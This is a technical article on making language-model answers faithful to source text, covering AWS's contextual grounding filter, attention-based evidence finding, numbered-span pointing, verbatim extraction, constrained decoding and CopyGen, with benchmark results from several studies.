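Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a filter that withholds unsupported answers as part of Bedrock Guardrails, a set of controls for applications built on language models. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* explains how it works:

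1. The application supplies the source text, the user's question and the model's response.
2. The filter gives the response a grounding score, for whether the source supports it, and a relevance score, for whether it addresses the question.
3. If either score is below the threshold that the operator has set, the filter blocks the response and shows a prepared message instead. The operator can also choose to record the problem without blocking anything.

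This is closer to dropping than to backing off, since the filter doesn't search the source for a better answer. But its test differs from a string test. In one of the documentation's examples, the source gives London as the capital of the UK and Tokyo as the capital of Japan, and the user asks for the capital of Japan. The response "The capital of Japan is London" should get a low grounding score. A string test would accept the answer "London" alone, because the word is in the source.

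A banking example shows the same difference. The source gives 23.99% as the charge for late credit card payments, but a response gives it as the card's transaction charge. AWS classes the response as ungrounded even though it copies the figure correctly.

Operators can set each threshold from 0 to 0.99. A higher threshold blocks more unsupported answers, and presumably more good ones. The documentation suggests starting at 0.7 for conversation and reasoning with the newer "Standard" version of the check. The score measures how well the source supports an answer. If it were instead the probability that the answer is right, 0.7 would correspond to a penalty of about 2.3. The older "Classic" version can give the same response a different score, so AWS tells operators who switch versions to test their thresholds on their own data.

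The filter's version also affects which right answers users lose. "Classic", the default, lowers the grounding score for anything the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences. "Standard" allows for reasoning and scores different wordings of the same answer more consistently. The filter accepts up to 100,000 characters of source text, enough for 100 passages of 100 words. When an application streams its response as the model writes it, the filter may detect an irrelevant answer only after the user has seen all of it.

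## How can a large language model be held to exact quotation?

Most current language models have only a decoder, which takes the instructions, passages and question as one long text and continues it with an answer. Without an encoder, these models have no cross-attention from which to extract a span, so the method of Xu and colleagues does not work on them unchanged. Developers can look for a substitute in the model's self-attention, have the model output the location of the text for software to copy, use another model for the extraction, or restrict the tokens the model can write.

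### Finding evidence with self-attention

Self-attention uses the same calculation as cross-attention, but each token attends to earlier tokens of the same text. The weights still add up to 1, but the passages share that total with the instructions, the question and the part of the answer already written. To get start and end probabilities, a system could keep only the weights on passage tokens and rescale them:

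α′ᵢ = αᵢ / Σⱼ αⱼ,

where the sum runs over the passage tokens. If "Tom" receives 12% of the attention and all the passages together receive 20%, its rescaled probability is 0.60.

How much attention reaches the passages at all is also informative. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-guided Attention Map Editing*, compare C, the average weight on a context token, with G, the average weight on a token the model has already written:

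lookback ratio = C / (C + G).

A classifier uses these ratios to flag text that the context probably doesn't support. The system then shifts attention towards the context and generates the flagged text again. With Llama2-7b, this reduced the number of news summaries with unsupported content from 510 to 410 out of 1,000, and raised exact match (EM) on TriviaQA from 83.8 to 86.8. Applying the shift to every head without the classifier helped slightly at low strength and ruined the summaries at high strength. With or without the classifier, the model still writes free text and isn't restricted to quoting the context.

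Locating an answer also requires choosing which attention heads to read. A retrieval head is one that attends to the words the model is copying. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) describes the original test, in which the model must retrieve an answer hidden in a long, irrelevant text. A head's score is the share of answer tokens for which its highest attention weight falls on the same token in the hidden answer. According to *DySCO* (2026), fewer than 5% of heads typically qualify, which is another reason not to average all the heads in a layer.

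This test gives a head no credit for attending to "Tom" when the model writes "Thomas", but a system needs the fallback precisely when the generated words aren't in the passage. A newer score uses the question instead of the answer. It sums a head's attention from the question's tokens to passages known to contain the evidence, then divides by the number of question tokens. *Query-focused and Memory-aware Reranker for Long Context Processing* (2026) uses this score on 1,000 sample questions to pick the 16 best heads, then ranks passages by the attention they receive from those heads.

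*On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* gets closer to a span, with a method that reads a single head:

1. The researchers wrote contexts with substituted answers, such as one that places Seattle's Space Needle in New York, so that a model could find the substitute only in the context.
2. They copied the activity of individual heads from a run with a corrupted context into a normal run, and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. Disabling about ten heads in this way was enough to bring it close to zero.
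3. Among these heads, they chose one whose attention was concentrated on the answer's words.
4. When the model answers a new question, the method finds the sentence to which this head attends most at each generated token, and returns the highest-scoring sentences as sources.

This identified sources better than asking the model to name them or choosing the sentence most similar to the answer. The heads also influence what the model writes. The researchers replaced the right answer in the context with something unrelated, such as a punctuation mark, and strengthened the attention to its position. The models then gave the replacement as their answer to 92% of the questions that they would otherwise have answered from memory.

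Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-guided Evidence Grounding for Spoken Question Answering*, give their 7-billion-parameter speech model a spoken question and written passages. The system scores each passage by averaging the model's attention over the heads, the passage's tokens and layers 10 to 28. It puts tags around every passage that scores above a threshold, then gives the tagged text to a second model, which writes the answer.

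As with BART-large, attention needed training to select evidence well. Yang and colleagues trained the speech model to write out only the relevant passages, which raised its F1 for selecting evidence on SQuAD from 43.5 to 80.0. The answers improved much less. Tags from the trained model raised GPT-4o Audio's EM on SQuAD from 88.5 to 88.9, while tags from the untrained model lowered it to 86.9. The largest gain was 4.4 points, for a different model on MuSiQue, whose questions require several pieces of evidence.

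These methods rank passages, show a source beside the answer or encourage the model to use the context, but none returns the span as the answer. A developer could back off to the sentence chosen by the single-head method whenever the generated answer isn't in the passages, but these studies did not measure how often that sentence would answer the question.

### Pointing to numbered text

A model can also give the location of the answer in its output, so that nobody has to read its attention. Mallick, Nayak and Bhattacharya (2023), in *Adapting Pre-trained Generative Models for Extractive Question Answering*, put a number before each word or sentence of the text and trained BART to write the numbers of those that belong to the answer. Suppose the passage is

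1 Ana 2 Ruiz 3 succeeded 4 Tom 5 Hale 6 in 7 2015.

For the question "Who ran the library before Ana Ruiz?", the model should write "4 5", and software copies "Tom Hale". The model never writes the name, so it can't misspell it or turn it into "Thomas Hale". The method needs only the model's output, so it suits decoder-only models and models behind an API as well as encoder-decoder models like BART.

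For longer answers, the model can list every number, as in "4 5 6 7", or only the first and last of each stretch, as in "4 7". The two formats worked about equally well. The model can write a number that doesn't exist or a stretch that ends before it starts, but software can detect and remove these errors. Fewer than 1% of the numbers were invalid.

The table gives F1 scores, multiplied by 100, for models that listed every number. Answers are whole sentences in MASHQA and WikiQA and shorter phrases in the other datasets.

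| Dataset | BART-base writes the answer | BART-base writes numbers | BART-large writes numbers | BART-large, no numbers in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASHQA | 41 | 68 | 71 | 64 |
| WikiQA | 40 | 64 | 71 | 36 |
| MultiSpanQA | 78 | 77 | 82 | 53 |
| BioASQ7b | 31 | 49 | 52 | 6 |
| BioASQ8b | 29 | 46 | 51 | 7 |

On four of the five datasets, writing numbers worked much better than writing the answer. The last column shows why the text needs visible numbers. Without them the model has to count to find the answer, and it almost always failed on BioASQ, where it has to count individual tokens. A model asked for character positions in an unnumbered text would probably struggle too.

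Numbering every word makes the input much longer, which Mallick and colleagues list as a limitation. Numbering sentences adds less length, but then the shortest possible answer is a whole sentence. The scores are also somewhat inflated because the researchers shortened long texts to a passage that always contained the answer, removing about two-thirds of the sentences in MASHQA.

A wrong number within the valid range is more serious. If the model writes "1 2" instead of "4 5", the software copies "Ana Ruiz" perfectly, and nothing in the output shows the error. A string test could at least catch a misspelt name.

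Another method adds a pointer network to a language model. *Hybrid Generative-Tagging Decoding for Efficient Product Attribute-Value Extraction* (2026) describes a system that extracts facts such as brand or colour from product descriptions. A small pointer network uses the language model's internal vectors to score each token as a possible start or end of a value, and software copies the highest-scoring span. If a value can't be copied, the language model generates it as ordinary text.

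The start scores share a softmax with a "null" option, so if the text doesn't give a product's colour, the probability can go to "null" and the system copies nothing. Attention extraction has no such option. Unlike numbering the text, the added network requires access to the model's internals. It also requires training, which numbering doesn't if the model follows instructions well. In 2023, Mallick and colleagues could not get Flan-T5 to write usable numbers from eight examples, though current models would presumably do better.

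### Copying with a separate extractor

Kovacs, Schmitt and Recski (2025), in *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, divide the work between extraction and writing:

1. An extractor, which can be a prompted language model or a small trained classifier, selects the relevant sentences of the source.
2. A language model drafts a template for the answer.
3. The system fills the template with the selected sentences, word for word.

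Their system scored 42.0% in a competition on answering questions from clinical notes, above the organisers' baseline, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model. The developers then turned the approach into VerbatimRAG, an open-source framework.

A template makes a set of quotations easier to read, but because a model writes the template, only the sentences inserted into it are guaranteed to be exact quotations. If the template contained "Tom Hale was dismissed for the following reason" and the system inserted "Ana Ruiz succeeded Tom Hale in 2015", the answer would be false even though the quotation was exact.

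The extractor can also choose the wrong sentences. *ACL-Verbatim* applies VerbatimRAG to research papers on language technology. Its 150-million-parameter classifier had a higher word-level F1 than the large language models, but about a third of the words it quoted were outside the passages that human annotators chose (65.4% precision). It also missed more than half of the words in those passages (45.4% recall). Slightly over half of its quotations had most of their text outside the annotated passages.

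The language models made a different trade-off. With a prompt that asked for whole paragraphs, Mistral Small found 73.0% of the relevant words, but only 34.2% of what it quoted was relevant. Annotators had marked 53 of the 100 retrieved text sections as irrelevant. The classifier returned nothing for 60 of the 100, and Mistral returned nothing for 35. One query was about how many training examples remained after downsampling in work on hate speech detection. The retrieved section contained dataset sizes but nothing about downsampling. The classifier correctly returned nothing, while four of the other extractors quoted figures or text about something else.

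The classifier learned from about 21,000 examples labelled by Qwen 3.6 35B, yet its F1 was higher than Qwen's with the same prompt (53.6 to 46.7). Its precision was higher but its recall was lower, so a reader who worries more about missed evidence than irrelevant quotations might still prefer the larger Qwen model.

The benchmark has 20 computer-generated queries and 100 query–section pairs, too few to settle which kind of extractor is better. The researchers also annotated it themselves and describe the task as subjective. For one query about parsing, they kept one 92-character sentence from a 4,700-character section but three-quarters of another section. Some words counted as errors may therefore be reasonable choices.

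### Restricting the next token

In constrained decoding, the model still generates the answer, but the system blocks any token that would break a rule. To enforce exact quotation, the rule could allow only tokens that continue some span of the passages. At each step, the system sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

Developers often worry that such restrictions make a model less accurate. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that this can't happen if the right answer obeys the rule and the prompt stays the same. Let Zₜ be the total probability of the allowed tokens at step t, as the model writes the answer y. The probability of an allowed answer becomes

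P′(y) = P(y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T).

Each Z is at most 1, so dividing by their product can't lower the probability of y. In the earlier library example, the passage was "Tom Hale retired", and the model gave "Tom Hale" a probability of 0.299 without restrictions. The words of the passage had a total probability of 0.51 as the first token, because much of the rest went to "Thomas". After "Tom", the allowed options, "Hale" and stopping, added up to 0.98, and after "Tom Hale" they added up to 0.97. The constrained probability is therefore

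0.299 / (0.51 × 0.98 × 0.97) ≈ 0.62.

Nguyen and colleagues found a similar but smaller benefit from constraints, though they tested reasoning tasks rather than quotation. Six Qwen models had to join the last letters of several names, and a second model extracted the final answer from their reasoning. Constraining this extraction step raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points.

The proof also shows that a constraint does harm when the right answer breaks the rule, because that answer's probability falls to zero. A rule that allows only spans excludes "60%" where the passage has "sixty percent", and usually excludes a count that the reader has to work out. It also doesn't remove wrong spans. "Ana Ruiz" and "Tom Hale" are both spans in the passage, so the rule allows both, and both gain probability when it excludes "Thomas".

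### Knowing where a quotation ends

In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models copy long passages from a text they are given. The models had to extract contract clauses, blocks of code and evidence from scientific papers, and to reproduce random keys like those used to log in to servers. An answer counted as right only if it matched the target exactly, apart from blank lines and similar differences in spacing.

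The models made two main kinds of error. They departed from the source mid-passage, for example by writing "Ipv" instead of "IPv" in a key, or they kept copying past where the quotation should have ended. Some also stopped too early.

The table gives average EM over three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The two fine-tuning rows are calculated from the published scores for each model.

| Method | Contracts | Papers | Code | Random keys | Average |
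|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 13.7 | 62.3 | 76.9 | 54.5 | 51.9 |
| Blocking tokens that don't continue the source | 0.0 | 62.5 | 89.4 | 54.5 | 51.6 |
| Copying the longest match | 0.0 | 12.4 | 92.9 | 0.0 | 26.3 |
| CopyGen | 23.6 | 86.4 | 82.7 | 88.4 | 70.3 |
| Fine-tuning, ordinary decoding | 95.0 | 90.6 | 98.3 | 81.3 | 91.3 |
| Fine-tuning and CopyGen | 95.3 | 90.8 | 99.0 | 95.7 | 95.2 |

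Blocking tokens gave no average gain for two reasons. First, the contract task required the clauses inside JSON, a structured data format whose brackets and field names aren't in the contract, so the rule excluded every right answer. This is the harmful case in the proof. On the other three tasks, the rule raised the average from 64.6 to 68.8, and nearly all of the gain came from code. Second, the rule can't determine where the model should start, and it can't prevent the model from copying too much, because the sentence after the right ending is also in the source.

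CopyGen, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, adds three small trained networks to a model whose own parameters stay fixed. It works in four steps:

1. Find the longest run of recently written tokens that also occurs in the source. If it is shorter than five tokens, let the model write normally.
2. If the run is long enough, one network decides whether to start copying.
3. Another network predicts how many tokens to copy, and the system proposes that many from the source.
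4. The language model scores each proposed token, a third network adjusts the score, and the system accepts tokens until one fails.

The score in the last step is the source margin, Δ = o(source token) − max o(other token), where o is the model's raw score for a token before the softmax. A positive margin means the model scores the source token above every other token. Most correctly copied tokens have large margins, while the margins of errors cluster around zero.

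Suppose "IPv" has a margin of −0.2 in the middle of a key because the model scores "Ipv" slightly higher. At the end of a clause, where the quotation should stop, the next source token has a margin of +0.3. Adding 1 to every margin would correct the first error but make the second harder to fix. CopyGen's third network also takes the model's internal state as input, so it can raise the first margin and lower the second. With Qwen3-8B, adding 1 to every margin raised average EM on the three practical tasks from 58.0 to 59.5, while the trained network raised it to 72.9.

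Copying many tokens in one step also made generation about 15 times faster on average. CopyGen makes exact quotation more likely but doesn't guarantee it, because it returns to ordinary writing whenever it rejects a proposal. An operator who needs a guarantee still has to check the finished quotation against the source or have software copy the quotation from the source.

It also needs suitable training data. When Zhang and colleagues trained the networks on two of the practical tasks and tested them on the third, Qwen3-8B's average rose from 58.0 to only 65.5, and its score on contracts did not improve.

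Fine-tuning the language model itself helped much more than CopyGen did, raising the average from 51.9 to 91.3. Adding CopyGen to the fine-tuned model improved the three practical tasks by less than a point each, and most of its gain came from the random keys. On ordinary text, most of the errors seem to be ones a model can learn to avoid from examples, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that exact copying needs explicit control during decoding. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much stronger model, copied 99.2% of the random keys correctly but only 56.0% of the contract clauses, so reproducing characters was not its main difficulty.

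These scores measure copying, so they aren't comparable with EM on Natural Questions. In the paper task, for example, the prompt named the section and gave the opening words of the passage, so the model didn't have to find the answer. A model could score 100 on this test and still quote the wrong passage in reply to a real question.

### Exact quotations of the wrong text

Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, tested whether guaranteed quotations are also the right ones. Their system writes an answer in its own words and follows each claim with the number of a document and a quotation from it. They compared three ways of getting the quotation:

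- Prompting: the model is free to write anything but has instructions to quote exactly.
- Constraining: while the model writes a quotation, it can choose only tokens that continue the text of the document.
- Repairing: the model writes freely, and software replaces an inexact quotation with the most similar text in the document.

Repairing uses Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in both together. If the model quotes "Ana Ruiz succeeded Thomas Hale in 2015" where the document has "Tom", the texts share six of eight words, a similarity of 0.75. That is above the researchers' threshold of 0.7, so the software would replace the quotation with the document's sentence. But the measure ignores word order, so if the model quoted "Tom Hale succeeded Ana Ruiz in 2015", the similarity would be 1 even though the two sentences contradict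 each other. The software would correct the quotation but leave the false claim before it unchanged.

The table compares the citations with annotated evidence. The first figure is the F1 for choosing the right documents, and the second is the F1 for quoting the right text.

| Method and model | ASQA | BioASQ | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, Qwen3-8B | 33.9 / 12.8 | 58.1 / 6.2 | 56.4 / 5.6 |
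| Constraining, Qwen3-8B | 74.6 / 55.1 | 43.4 / 17.4 | 65.8 / 27.2 |
| Repairing, Qwen3-8B | 81.0 / 61.9 | 49.3 / 24.2 | 53.9 / 28.4 |
| Prompting, Gemma-3-12B | 18.2 / 12.4 | 36.6 / 28.8 | 42.2 / 16.0 |
| Constraining, Gemma-3-12B | 39.4 / 30.0 | 38.9 / 20.8 | 56.1 / 27.3 |
| Repairing, Gemma-3-12B | 53.2 / 41.8 | 43.4 / 20.9 | 44.2 / 30.1 |

Constraining the models to quote exactly usually improved their choice of text, but they often still quoted text other than the annotated evidence. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, Gemma did worse with the constraint than without it. Both models chose the right document more reliably than the right words in it. On BioASQ, 81.8% of citations were to the first two of the five documents, which suggests that a document's position influenced the choice.

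Some unmatched quotations may still be useful, despite the low score. The models often cited only some of the relevant documents, which lowers F1 even if each quotation is good. GPT-5.4 also judged that most quotations supported the claims before them. However, the model writes the claim and the quotation together, so Yeginbergen and colleagues caution that the two may resemble each other even when the source doesn't support the claim.

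Guaranteed quotations can also mean fewer answers. If the output broke the required format, the system tried up to three more times and then declined to answer. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, about 40% of attempts ended without an answer. Yeginbergen and colleagues suggest that the documents may not have stated the evidence explicitly enough to quote.

Exact quotation also needs a definition. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of quotations in answers to clinical questions, accepts a quotation that differs from the source only in details such as capitalization, spacing and the style of quotation marks. It also accepts omissions marked by an ellipsis, if at least two of the remaining fragments have ten or more characters and all fragments of that length appear in the source in the same order. These rules allow normal editing, but they can also accept an omission that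 reverses the meaning. If a guideline said "The drug is safe for adults but not for children", the quotation "The drug is safe … for children" would pass.

### What a quotation leaves out

A quotation rarely answers a yes-or-no question by itself. For example, Kovacs and colleagues' template can introduce quoted evidence on whether a drug is safe for children, but if the template also adds the answer "no", that word is not a quotation.

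Yeginbergen and colleagues measured how the citation requirement affected the answers. On BioASQ's yes-or-no questions, the prompted system had a macro F1 score of 81.8, compared with 69.5 for the repairing system and 63.9 for the constrained system. On BioASQ's short factual questions, scored by word overlap with a reference answer, the prompted system scored lowest, with 42.2 compared with 52.6 for the repairing system and 52.3 for the constrained system. The constrained system also did worst on ExpertQA's yes-or-no questions, scoring 38.5 compared with 60.7 for the prompted system.

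Yeginbergen and colleagues attribute the prompted system's higher yes-or-no scores to answers it gives without citations, and argue that a correct answer without evidence isn't good enough for this task. That is reasonable if every claim must have a source, but a user who mainly needs the right answer is still worse off when the BioASQ score falls by 18 points.

These figures probably understate what a quotation-only system would lose, because the models could still write the answer in their own words before quoting. A user who gets only quotations also has to interpret them. "He retired in 2015" is of little use without the sentence that says who "he" is, and if two quotations give the populations of two cities, the user has to make the comparison. Longer quotations supply more context but take longer to read and are more likely to include irrelevant text.

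Neither Yeginbergen and colleagues nor *ACL-Verbatim* tested whether people understood quotations as well as generated answers, or whether they checked quotations more often. The existing scores measure how well a system selects text, but a short answer with a quotation beside it might serve many users better than either alone.
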